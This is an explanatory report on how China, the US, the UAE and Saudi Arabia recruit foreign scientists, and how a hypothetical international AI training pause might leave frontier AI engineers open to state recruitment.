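# State talent-recruitment programs and frontier AI engineers during a training pause

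## What is a state talent-recruitment program, and why would a training pause matter to it?

A state talent-recruitment program is a government scheme that finds, pays, admits or employs skilled people from abroad. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best-known example. Britain, Canada, France and Singapore also have schemes, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia recruit through state-backed laboratories and residency permits. Most of these schemes cover science in general, but several governments now especially want frontier AI engineers, the small group of researchers and engineers who have helped train the most capable AI models.

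A government that wants to hire a frontier AI engineer normally has to compete with a company that pays very well and owns or rents the computers the work needs. A training pause, which is an agreed halt by companies or states to training AI models above a set scale, would change this competition. No such agreement between states exists, and the halts that OpenAI and other companies announced in 2026 were each company's own decision. An agreed halt would produce idled engineers, meaning frontier AI engineers whose usual work the pause has stopped, whether or not they still have a job. It would probably also reduce an engineer's lowest acceptable offer, the smallest total offer for which he or she would move, by an amount that depends on whether the old employer keeps paying.

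### The American definitions and the four tools

The US National Science Foundation's *National Security Presidential Memorandum-33 Implementation Guidance* (2023), which covers federally funded research, defines a foreign talent-recruitment program as an effort that a foreign government organizes, manages or funds to recruit science and technology professionals or students of any citizenship. This definition takes the perspective of a country that could lose people to such programs. Many programs are meant to get recruits to move. Others let them keep a US post while being paid by a foreign institution, and some tell participants to hide the arrangement.

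Three months later, *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (Prabhakar, 2024), issued by the director of the White House science office, defined these programs by compensation. The definition covers any position that brings cash, research money, free travel, an honorific title or a promise of later pay from a foreign country or an entity based in one. Read literally, it includes an ordinary salaried job at a private firm in Toronto. It does not mention visas, although some engineers may value a right to settle more than a grant.

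American law calls a talent program "malign" only if its contract asks for something improper, such as secrecy toward the employer, a duty to recruit others or the unauthorized transfer of data. The sponsor must also be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are the named ones) or an institution or program on a government list, so an identical contract from a British ministry would not count as malign. The bans on joining malign programs apply only to staff of federal research agencies and people on federally funded projects. An engineer at a private AI company who has no federal grant can therefore join any program without breaking them. During a pause, the work the recruit went to do would matter more than the sponsor's identity, but the legal definition does not depend on that work.

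Governments have four tools for recruiting people. They can pay them, grant them the right to live and work in the country, offer them jobs in state-backed laboratories, or send officials to look for candidates. France's Choose France for Science scheme uses the first. *비자 발급하던 정부가 이력서를 뒤진다… 헤드헌터가 된 정부*, by the South Korean reporter 이 (October 2026), explains that a foreign researcher and a French university or institute draw up a project together, and the state covers up to half of its cost, which can include the researcher's own pay. China's K visa uses only the second tool. Since October 2025, young foreigners with a suitable science degree or research record have been able to apply without a Chinese employer or host and look for one after arriving. As an example of the third, Singapore's government often cites Anders Jacobsen Skanderup, who works on tracking cancer through blood tests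 and AI at the genome institute of A*STAR, the state research agency. State-backed laboratories in the Gulf use the same tool to hire people to work on AI itself.

The fourth tool is active recruitment, which means seeking out and approaching particular people abroad rather than admitting those who apply. Britain's Global Talent Taskforce, which reports to the prime minister's office and the Treasury, is an example. In August 2026 it was hiring two account managers on salaries of up to £68,328. According to the advertisement, Government Recruitment Service's *Global Talent Account Manager* (2026), they were to manage a portfolio of "high-priority individuals", maintain a "talent master tracker" and resolve problems with visas, tax and relocation. The taskforce chose to recruit AI specialists first.

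In practice, governments combine these tools. China, for example, has paired its visa for scientists with lucrative research grants (The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, 2026). But active recruitment is likely to matter more for frontier AI engineers than for people in most fields, because a government seeking a few hundred people can approach them one by one.

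### What frontier AI engineers know, and how many there are

AI companies and universities publish a great deal about how to build models, so a state would pay engineers for the knowledge that papers leave out. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that advocates an international halt, cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint at larger scale. He also cites 2025 work that found that several of the most important algorithmic improvements help by different amounts in small and large training runs. Someone has to pay for a large run to learn which ideas still work. The engineers who watched the run know which ideas worked and which failed, and companies have little reason to publish the failures.

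Other fields call this tacit knowledge and have studied it for longer. *Tl;dr* (2024), a paper on why AI will not replace software engineers, defines it as undocumented knowledge in an engineer's head that is hard to recover from the code and lost when the engineer leaves. Particle physics offers a closer parallel. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a design study for a proposed collider, lists what experienced detector builders know and never publish: failures that appeared only in operation, calibration troubles, and compromises that turned out to matter. A newcomer with the published scaling laws may follow them past the point where some mechanical or thermal limit takes over. The sociologists Collins and Thorne, whose argument is summarized in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), think that even the judgement of which papers to take seriously forms in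 conversation inside small, closed groups of experts. If that holds for AI, one hired engineer brings only part of the knowledge, and a state would do better to hire several who have worked together.

There is less evidence from AI laboratories themselves than from these parallels, and two points complicate it. First, Scher reports an analysis by his colleague Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half of the innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips. So a state with few chips could still put an idled engineer to some use, and nobody could reliably detect a cluster that small, though tests of the results at scale would be much easier to notice. Second, Scher thinks AI systems will likely do a substantial share of this research, perhaps all of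 it, by the time any agreement takes effect. In that case, a state might care more about getting a capable model than about hiring the people who built one. How much governments would bid for engineers therefore depends heavily on how long human experience stays scarce.

Frontier AI talent is scarce for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate starts with the people six companies credited on one model each: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. These add up to 2,708. The paper raises the figure to 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and some others, which do not disclose enough for a count.

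They place a critical group, "likely numbering in the hundreds", within that number. They cite only one interview as evidence, from 2025, in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, put the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget at "sub-150". A much broader count is the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, most of whom have presumably never worked on a frontier training run.

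These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. A credit list may include people who never touched the training run and omit some who did. The six models also come from different years, so an engineer who changed employers could appear twice. The paper's argument is that governments could keep track of the relevant people, which is easier to support if there are few of them, though it also gives the larger figures. Scher's later paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier development. The estimates therefore range from about 150 to tens of thousands, depending on whether a government wants people to lead a training run or to staff it.

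The three Chinese models account for 544 of the 2,708 names in the count, about a fifth, and the rest are listed for models from American companies. On this evidence, most idled engineers would come from American firms, and China would have a smaller group of its own to find work for. The lists are also public, so an official with a talent tracker could start from the same pages that Scher and colleagues used for their count.

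### What a pause would stop and what it would leave lawful

How many of these people a pause would leave idle depends on its terms. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers specific terms, which would limit the size of training runs and the content of research. It is a proposal from advocates, and no government has adopted it.

The size limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so the limit is below the compute used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need advance approval from inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, roughly what sixteen H100s can do in a week, anyone could train freely. Further training of existing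 models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

A size limit alone would leave engineers free to get more out of each operation, a gain that has historically been an estimated factor of about three a year. The draft therefore also restricts four kinds of research: much better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites to escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international technical body would classify all restricted research as either prohibited, which would have to stop, or controlled, which could continue under monitoring. Controlled research therefore counts as permitted work, meaning AI work that a pause agreement still allows. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling or robots for specific tasks, is also permitted work. Companies could also keep running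 their existing models.

The authors of the draft do not go through the jobs in an AI company. Applied to those jobs, its articles would sort people roughly like this:

| Usual work | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Planning and running the largest training runs | Stopped |
| Inventing training methods for general-purpose models | Stopped where the technical body classes the work as prohibited |
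| Further training of existing models | Lawful up to 10^23 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22 |
| Running existing chatbots and other services | Lawful |
| Building AI for one application, such as medical diagnosis | Lawful; the technical body can exempt large runs from the ceiling |
| Testing models for safety | Lawful, with the same possible exemption |

The engineers in the first two rows would be idled, and their unwritten knowledge is the hardest to replace. An engineer who keeps a chatbot service running would hardly notice the pause at first. But the proposal also seeks to stop algorithmic progress, which includes advances in inference, meaning the running of a finished model. Someone whose job is to make a model cheaper to run might therefore keep the routine work but lose the research. The boundary between permitted and prohibited work could also change. The head of the technical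 body could redraw it immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk, and a longer change would need the consent of a council that at first consists of the United States and China. An engineer with permitted work in March could be idled in April, and that risk might make an offer from a government that promised more stability look better.

Engineers who are idle in this sense are not necessarily unemployed. A company with income from its existing models could keep its training staff for months or years, working on applications or doing very little. Scher and colleagues accept that some experts may end up unemployed, but do not estimate how many. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once such research became a crime. He calls the figure speculative and says that it depends on credible enforcement.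 If effort tracked headcount, and all 5,000 technical staff had been doing frontier research (some surely had not), at least 4,500 would have to find something else to do, and between 50 and 500 people's worth of banned work would continue. The upper figure is about the size of the critical group, though the lower one is small compared with any large company.

A government might recruit idled engineers for permitted work, such as hospital software, weather models or jobs in its own civil service. It might also recruit them for a breakout, in which a state resumes banned development, openly or in secret, to get ahead of the others. A party, meaning a state that has joined the agreement, would violate it by hosting prohibited research, while a non-party has made no such commitment. The open questions are which countries would bid for these engineers, for which kind of work, and whether a treaty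 could discourage the bidding. A draft like this one bans assisting prohibited research and provides for monitoring where former researchers work, but it binds only the states that sign it.

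## How has China recruited scientists from abroad?

Chinese universities were already competing for researchers abroad in the 1990s. The Hundred Talents Plan supported 1,069 recruits between 1994 and 2004, 702 of them from overseas, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Strategies for Nurturing and Supporting STI Talents in China* (2025), a study of what Japan could learn from Chinese policy. A later scheme, Changjiang Scholars, created special professorships that did not count toward a university's staffing limit. Universities could not fill all of these posts through their own searches, and many took recommendations from Chinese embassies and consulates. So when the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, it could draw on universities' experience hiring from abroad and diplomats' experience finding candidates.

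### The Thousand Talents Plan

The government first aimed to attract about 1,000 people in five to ten years, and it had recruited more than 1,500 by 2012. Applicants could be of any nationality, but they normally had to be 55 or younger and hold a doctorate from outside China. They also needed a professor's rank at a prominent foreign institution, a senior position in a well-known international company, command of a core technology, or another background in innovation or start-ups that China urgently needed. These rules suited established academics. A frontier AI engineer without a doctorate would not have met them, even with extensive experience of training runs.

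A host institution in China usually put the candidate forward. Wuhan University's *Thousand Talents Program*, a recruitment page last updated in October 2014, describes the steps. Candidates sent a CV and a letter naming the school they hoped to join, along with copies of degrees, overseas work contracts, patents and proof that they had led projects. Consultants for the school assessed each file, and if the consultants approved, the school passed it to the ministries. The Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Communist Party's Organization Department, which oversees personnel decisions, then evaluated the candidates. Those they chose signed a contract with the university and started work.

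On the youth track, employers who knew the field chose the candidates, and the state paid. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that an employer such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences had to identify the people it wanted and apply on their behalf. If China recruited idled engineers the same way, its AI companies and institutes would probably choose them, and they would judge the engineers' experience better than officials could.

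Wuhan offered a distinguished professor 600,000 to 800,000 yuan a year. The national government added a living allowance of 1 million yuan, and the university provided either a home of about 150 square meters or 500,000 yuan for settling in. Foreign spouses and children could apply for residence permits. The largest sum was 3 to 20 million yuan to start a laboratory, with the upper figure equal to 25 years of the highest salary. This money may have mattered more than the pay to an experimental scientist, who needs a laboratory to keep working. An AI engineer would need computing power instead, and 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million at the exchange rate of early 2026) would buy very little by a frontier company's standards.

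In 2010 officials added a youth track to the Thousand Talents Plan for scientists under 40 with a doctorate from a top foreign university and at least three years of research experience. It became the plan's largest branch. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise (2020), in *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military*, compiled lists of 3,586 people the government selected between 2011 and 2018. Each was to receive a lump sum of 500,000 yuan, a position at a Chinese institution and several years of research funding. Most were Chinese postdoctoral researchers or professors working abroad. The lists up to 2016 include the previous employers of 2,350 people, about two thirds of whom had worked in the United States. Of the 2,350, Harvard had employed 77, Stanford 67 and Germany's Max Planck Society 52. The share from the United States fell from 72% in 2011 to 61% in 2016, although their number grew.

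These lists show whom the government chose, including some people who declined. At least one scholar noted on his CV that he had turned the award down because it conflicted with his job at an American university. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise checked the lists by looking up 100 of the people online. In January 2020, 75 of them worked at the university named in the lists, 15 at other Chinese universities and 10 at companies or other institutions. Most of those selected therefore seem to have gone to China, at least among people with a traceable online profile.

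The total number of recruits across all branches is less certain, because the Chinese government has deleted its records of the plan from the internet. The Japanese agency cites an estimate by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, of at least 7,000 recruits between 2008 and 2016. *The Quiet Rebranding of China's Global Talent Pipeline*, a blog post by Strider, an American company that sells tools for detecting such recruitment, gives more than 7,000 for 2008 to 2018. Officials kept making youth awards until 2018, so 7,000 is better read as a minimum.

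### Part-time posts and paid recruiters

Long-term recruits had to work full-time in China for at least three years, and foreigners on this track had to spend at least nine months of each year there. The short-term track required only two months a year, so a scientist could keep a laboratory in Boston or Munich and run a second one in China during the summer. This was convenient for the scientist and connected the Chinese host to a working foreign laboratory, but the scientist then owed time and results to two employers. The Japanese agency describes recruits who returned to their old universities when their term ended and left a "joint laboratory" in China. The home university continued to support the scientist, while it was unclear which institution owned the results.

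Governments in China also paid people abroad to find candidates. The Japanese agency, drawing on the Australian institute's research, puts the number of overseas recruitment centers at 600 or more. They operated under the names of hometown associations, alumni groups, professional bodies and Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. A center could receive up to $20,000 a year for running costs, and a bonus if it recruited a scientist. Its agreement could set quotas for technical information as well as for people, which partly explains why American officials came to see the whole system as a channel for taking technology.

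The Chinese Communist Party's United Front Work Department handles the Party's relations with groups outside it. As part of the search for recruits, an organization affiliated with the department reportedly held data on 12 million overseas scientists, 2.2 million of them Chinese. A state that can keep records on that scale could easily track the few thousand technical staff of the leading AI companies.

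### The American response

Recruiting a scientist is not a crime in the United States. American officials told Reuters for an August 2023 investigation, republished in the Taipei Times, that a university researcher may break the law by concealing a Chinese affiliation while spending federal research money, by illegally sharing proprietary information or by violating export controls. The Justice Department brought such cases under its China Initiative, a campaign begun in 2018 against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors charged several scientists with hiding their participation in a talent plan.

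CSET's *Mapping China's Sprawling Efforts to Recruit Scientists* reports that the people charged had taken part in a wide array of programs, not only Thousand Talents, and included Chinese citizens in China, members of the diaspora and foreigners. CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* lists 43 national programs, and CSET found information on more than 200 others run by lower levels of government.

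American officials also feared that recruits would help China's armed forces. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise found in their lists that 299 of the 3,586 young scientists (8.3%) received offers from eleven institutions with close ties to the military or the defense industry. Thirty-six of the offers came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Of the 22 scientists in that group whose previous jobs are known, 13 had worked in the United States. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise conclude that the danger was real but that the great majority of recruits went to civilian universities. The true share with military ties could be somewhat higher, because a military university with tighter security may have kept its recruits off the public lists. Recruits in civilian posts could also do military research.

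The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, after critics accused it of casting suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. That August, Congress created a legal category of "malign" talent programs in the CHIPS and Science Act. Prosecutors under the initiative had needed to prove fraud, false statements or theft, but the new law bars members of malign programs from federally funded projects even if they have disclosed their membership.

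Most Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering stayed in the United States, according to National Science Foundation figures cited by Simon (2026) in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy. From the early 2000s to the late 2010s, between 85% and 95% were still in the country at least five years after graduating. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still there in 2023, which is only slightly lower even though this group lived through the whole of the China Initiative.

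That is weak evidence that the prosecutions did little harm. China's pandemic travel controls probably kept some people in the United States who would otherwise have gone home. The figures also cover recent graduates, whereas the best-known defendants were established professors. Nor do they show whether scientists who stayed gave up Chinese collaborators or stopped applying for federal grants. Simon himself argues that broad restrictions shrink American research capacity, push talent elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to do without American training, though he supports tighter controls in sensitive fields. Helen Toner of CSET has made a similar point about AI, calling cuts to American research funding and limits on foreign students a "big gift" to China, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

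Prosecution may also have made Chinese offers less attractive. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some Chinese scientists, especially those with foreign citizenship or permanent residence, feared that joining a program would expose them to an American investigation or close off careers elsewhere. Prosecution could have made some scientists less willing to stay in the United States and also less willing to sign a contract with the Chinese state.

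### How the plan disappeared and Qiming replaced it

In September 2018 the Chinese government removed information about the Thousand Talents Plan from the internet, and by 2020 a search on Baidu, China's main search engine, found nothing about it. Strider's analysts write that officials told foreign governments the program had ended and discouraged people in China from using its name in correspondence.

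Recruitment continued. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology took over the plan and the agency that ran it, and opened a new scheme for high-level foreign experts with similar conditions. The scheme had separate parts for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas investment, and for researchers under 45. CSET's *2020 National Foreign Expert Project Application Guide*, a translation of the official rules, shows that funding was tied to projects and that a host had to reapply after three years at most. The employer also had to sign a salary contract with any expert who spent more than a month in China.

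Reuters reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023, spoke to three people with knowledge of the matter, and concluded that the main replacement for the earlier recruitment program was Qiming, or "Enlightenment". Qiming pays more than its predecessor and is overseen by a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Two of the sources said it recruits in fields including "sensitive" or "classified" ones, such as semiconductors. The chip industry had a particular need for recruits, because a government think tank and an industry association forecast in 2021 that it would be short of about 200,000 people in 2023. In October 2022 the United States also restricted its citizens and permanent residents from helping China develop or make advanced chips.

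A typical recruit received a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Most successful applicants had studied at top American universities and had at least one doctorate. The bonuses were several times larger than the Thousand Talents Plan's national awards of 1 million yuan for a senior recruit and half that for a young one, although Strider describes Qiming's payments as identical to the plan's. Strider's description fits the Reuters figures only if Reuters' sources were adding city and provincial money to the national award. Otherwise, payments had risen several times over.

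Private headhunters did much of the searching. Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements for Qiming on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. One firm in Hangzhou sought people with doctorates and experience at large companies to help it recruit 5,000 overseas researchers. It advertised rewards of up to 15 million yuan for each researcher and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone whose nominee was selected. Headhunters who work on commission have reason to exaggerate such offers. Still, the advertisements are a clear example of active recruitment, and the state can deny involvement more easily than if its own officials had placed them.

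Qiming does not publish the names of its recruits. Reuters established that thousands of people had applied, but not how many had joined. One county-level city reported over 200 applicants for its talent programs, mainly Qiming, while only eight people selected the year before had returned to China. Recruiters could also offer people who were nervous about returning a job at a Chinese chip company's operations outside China. "Safer to have one foot in China, one foot out," one source said. The same arrangement could suit an idled engineer. A Chinese AI company could employ the engineer in Singapore or London, and he or she would not appear on a list of people who had moved to China.

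Little information about Qiming has come out since. In January 2025, the Japanese agency reported that it had found nothing about the program on the ministry's website and that companies' platforms take the applications. To learn what kinds of people Qiming recruits, the agency's researchers had to rely on posts on Zhihu and similar sites. One post was about a 2024 round, which suggests the program was still recruiting a year after the Reuters investigation. The researchers added that nobody could properly evaluate the program because the government has released no results.

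### Money from provinces and cities

Local governments pay on top of the national awards, sometimes much more. Guangdong, Shanghai and Tianjin set up their own versions of the Thousand Talents Plan while the national one was running. Qingdao, a port city in the east, attracted more than 1,500 people through various schemes between 2009 and 2014. The offers below come from the Reuters investigation, EyeShenzhen's *【Shenzhen's Policies on Recruiting Talents】Subsidizing talents* (2016), and two Shanghai Municipal Government notices, *Application guide for the 2025 Pudong 'Pearl Talent Plan' direct recognition channel* (2025) and *Hongkou launches funding for elite and young international talent* (2026).

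| Place and year | Offer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, 2016 | Up to 5 million yuan for research, and three years of rent subsidy for a start-up | A start-up by a high-level recruit from overseas |
| Wenzhou, 2022 | Up to 200 million yuan per person, including a personal award, start-up funding and housing | Selection for the Kunpeng Plan of Zhejiang province |
| Pudong district, Shanghai, 2025 | 500,000 yuan and a monthly housing subsidy | Three years of scientific work abroad; a promise to stay full-time with the employer for three years |
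| Hongkou district, Shanghai, 2026 | Up to 1 million yuan before tax | Recognition as "international top talent"; an employer established in the district |

Wenzhou's figure is an outlier. It is a maximum, and most of it would presumably go into a company or laboratory, but a medium-sized city was willing to commit up to that much to a single expert at a time when chips were the national priority. Zhejiang launched the Kunpeng Plan in 2019 to attract 200 technology experts in five years, and had 48 by June 2022. Some cities also pay employers. Huzhou, also in Zhejiang, offered them up to 1.5 million yuan if a candidate they recommended won a Qiming place.

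The main recipient of the Hongkou grant can share it with core members of his or her team. That would help a state that wanted several AI engineers who had already worked together, although 1 million yuan is a small sum to divide among a team. Pudong's conditions would cause more difficulty, because applicants must declare that they have no disputes over intellectual property, confidentiality agreements, non-compete clauses or limits on being paid for more than one job. An idled engineer whose old employer was still paying a salary and objected to the move would not qualify unless the district chose to overlook the dispute.

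Some of the money spent on local bidding only moves people around inside China. When researchers win a national title, other universities try to hire them away, and the Japanese agency describes institutions that lose a Changjiang Scholar almost as soon as they have one. In 2020 the Ministry of Education told universities to stop making titles a condition of employment and to stop competing for people through high pay. Pudong presumably asks for a three-year commitment because of the same problem.

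### The K visa and the next five-year plan

All of these schemes require a host university, company or institute to nominate the scientist or sign a contract. The K visa lets a scientist enter China without a host, whereas an ordinary work visa requires a contract before travel. K visa holders can start a business or take part in scientific exchange instead of taking a job.

The K visa provides no funding, and an experienced frontier AI engineer could usually find a Chinese employer without it. It would help most in the first months of a pause, when an engineer might want to compare several offers in person before resigning from a job that still paid. It would also help younger staff whom no recruiter had approached. A government trying to monitor departures from its AI companies would have less evidence, because if a visitor had no host, there would be no contract or nomination to find.

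China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, may make such entry more permanent. According to Strider's blog post *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan proposes a "high-tech talent immigration system" to move recruits from abroad into settled work in China faster. It also proposes a state-led "talent engine", which would attract leading experts by offering research autonomy, internationally competitive pay and good working conditions. The rules that would turn these aims into visas and contracts matter more than the aims themselves. Strider also describes provincial schemes for mixed appointments, such as Guangdong's formal arrangements for people to hold positions in industry and academia at the same time. If China extended such arrangements to foreigners, it would again have something close to the old short-term track.

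Strider claims that Beijing's city government has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" to recruit 1,000 leading scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in AI, information technology, synthetic biology and advanced materials. Strider suggests that the city would run it instead of the national government because of the attention that the original program drew. The claim warrants caution because the company earns money from clients who worry about Chinese recruitment, and a city's proposal can change or lapse before anyone receives an offer. But it is consistent with how Chinese cities have behaved since 2008. If the program does open on those terms, it will be unusual among the Chinese schemes described here in naming AI as a target, and a pause would give it many more potential recruits.

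## What do the UAE and Saudi Arabia offer AI engineers?

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the state often owns or funds the employer, so one government can create the job, set the salary, buy the chips and issue the residence permit. An engineer still negotiates with a laboratory, but the laboratory does not have to earn the money it offers. In China, by contrast, the state mostly pays universities and companies to hire people they have chosen themselves.

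### The UAE's university, laboratory and company

Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the UAE's oil, has built three institutions that hire AI researchers. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (MBZUAI) took its first students in 2021 and gives its graduate students full scholarships. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 the university opened a Silicon Valley laboratory for its Institute of Foundation Models, so an engineer in California could join without relocating. The institute also has staff in Abu Dhabi and Paris.

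The second is the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to a government research council. In 2023 it trained Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 3.5 trillion word fragments, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The run took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per word fragment. That is nearly four times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so a pause on those terms would forbid such a run.

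The Abu Dhabi institute that built Falcon had foreign help. The paper on Falcon's training data lists researchers from LightOn, a Paris company, alongside the institute's own staff, and three of the LightOn researchers soon founded their own start-up, Adaptive ML. Abu Dhabi could buy experience for a large training run, but it did not keep all of it. The institute's later models have been much smaller, perhaps because small models are cheaper to run and easier to give away, and perhaps because it had fewer people or chips for another large one.

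G42 is a technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. It is not purely a state body, since Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. G42 builds data centers and AI models, including Jais, an Arabic and English model it developed with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras.

Abu Dhabi also owns part of a competitor for these engineers, since its AI investment company, MGX, is a shareholder in OpenAI. MGX is also a partner in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that plans to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on American data centers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Through these ties, officials in Abu Dhabi would presumably know a good deal about which American teams a pause had idled.

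### Saudi Arabia's equivalents

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centers, models and AI products. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, came from the telecoms industry and the digital arm of the state oil company. The day after the launch, Humain announced a $5 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon's cloud business.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government department created in 2019, developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that Humain now uses in its chatbot. The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a graduate university on the Red Sea, is older and better known to scientists. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks with memory, has led its AI program since 2021. KAUST also has a supercomputer with about 2,800 Nvidia Grace Hopper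 chips, which are roughly comparable to H100s for training. Based on the figures used earlier, a machine of that size could reach the draft agreement's ceiling in about four days.

| Model and year | Builder | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B, 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, with LightOn | 180 billion | From scratch |
| Jais, 2023 | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras | 13 billion | From scratch |
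| AceGPT, 2023 | KAUST, with Chinese partners | Up to 13 billion | Meta's Llama 2 |
| ALLaM, 2024 | SDAIA | Up to 70 billion | Llama 2 for the largest versions |
| Falcon-H1, 2025 | Technology Innovation Institute | Up to 34 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think, 2025 | MBZUAI and G42 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |

Three of the six started from a model that an American or Chinese company had already trained. That is a sensible way to make a good Arabic chatbot or a cheap reasoning model, but it leaves the hardest part, the original large training run, to others. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models released in 2025 has 50 from the United States, 30 from China and none from the Gulf, although it covers only selected countries. An engineer who had worked on a frontier run would bring these laboratories experience they mostly lack.

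The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not seem to have hired many people from the companies that train the most capable models. Xing and Schmidhuber are eminent, but both came from academic research. The best-known recruits in both countries are professors and executives, who can attract students, choose projects and sign contracts. Less senior engineers may have moved from leading companies without anyone announcing it.

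### Long residency

When the UAE launched its golden visa in 2019, it offered ten years' residence to researchers and specialists as well as to people who put at least $545,000 into property. *The 'golden visa' isn't just for the rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the sociologist Kristin Surak of the London School of Economics, who regards the scheme as a mixture of labor and industrial policy. "You want a lead scientist? You call [the visa] gold," Surak said. Dubai has used it to fill particular gaps, giving golden visas to more than 1,400 nurses and midwives.

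The UAE government's *Golden visa* page lists artificial intelligence, big data and software engineering among its specialist subjects. Specialized professionals need a valid work permit, a bachelor's degree and a salary of at least 30,000 dirhams a month (about $98,000 a year), according to Legit.ng's *UAE announces categories eligible for 10-year Golden Visa through exceptional talent route*. Any frontier AI engineer would exceed that salary. *UAE Expands Golden Visa Program Eligibility*, a summary by the law firm EIG Law of changes announced in April 2026, gives the same salary for AI professionals with approved credentials. Scientists can also qualify through a recommendation from the Emirates Scientists Council.

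These conditions would suit an experienced engineer without a doctorate better than the Thousand Talents Plan did. An earlier version, the 2021 golden visa for coders, suited such an engineer even better, since people working for pioneering international technology firms could apply, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE to grand Goden Visa for Developers over the world*.

The weakness of the UAE's offer for an idled engineer is that the job must come before the residency. Invest in Dubai's *residency for specialists* page lists a valid UAE employment contract as a requirement, whereas China's K visa requires no host. Successful applicants from abroad get a six-month visa to enter, look around and settle. The UAE also has a visit visa for AI specialists, but Legit.ng's *UAE Publishes 4 Categories of Foreigners Eligible for Special Entry Visas* reports that the new visit visas each require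 a sponsor, an invitation or an itinerary. The contract requirement is a formality for an engineer whom a state laboratory already wants, because the laboratory can supply the contract.

Saudi Arabia introduced premium residency in 2019 for people who could pay 800,000 riyals for permanent residence or 100,000 riyals a year. In January 2024 the government added a renewable five-year permit for special talent, which costs 4,000 riyals (about $1,070). Applicants need an employment contract and a minimum salary. Holders can live in the country without a sponsoring employer, whereas Gulf countries have traditionally tied a foreigner's right to stay to one job.

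Long-term residence makes it less risky to take a job at a laboratory that might close or change direction, but it is not citizenship, which neither country normally gives to foreign workers. About 90% of the UAE's population are expatriates. An engineer deciding where to raise children might value a Canadian or British passport more than ten years' residence in Abu Dhabi.

### Untaxed pay and the people who still pay tax

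Neither country taxes salaries, so an employer there can match the take-home pay of a London company with a lower salary. The advantage is smaller for US citizens and green-card holders, because the United States taxes them wherever they live. In 2026 an American abroad can exclude only about $130,000 of salary from US tax, and an engineer in the Gulf has no local income tax to credit against the tax on the rest. Leaving California can still save state tax.

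Pay also has to compete with what other employers offer. Sonam Haider, a consultant who advises companies on moving staff, says in Khaleej Times' *UAE firms face AI, cloud, machine learning talent shortage* (2026) that UAE firms can find IT graduates but not people with deep applied experience. She says they compete for the same small pool of specialists as companies in San Francisco, London, Singapore and Toronto, and she counts lifestyle, tax and the quality of projects among the UAE's advantages. This is one consultant's account and mostly concerns private firms, which cannot spend as freely as a state laboratory.

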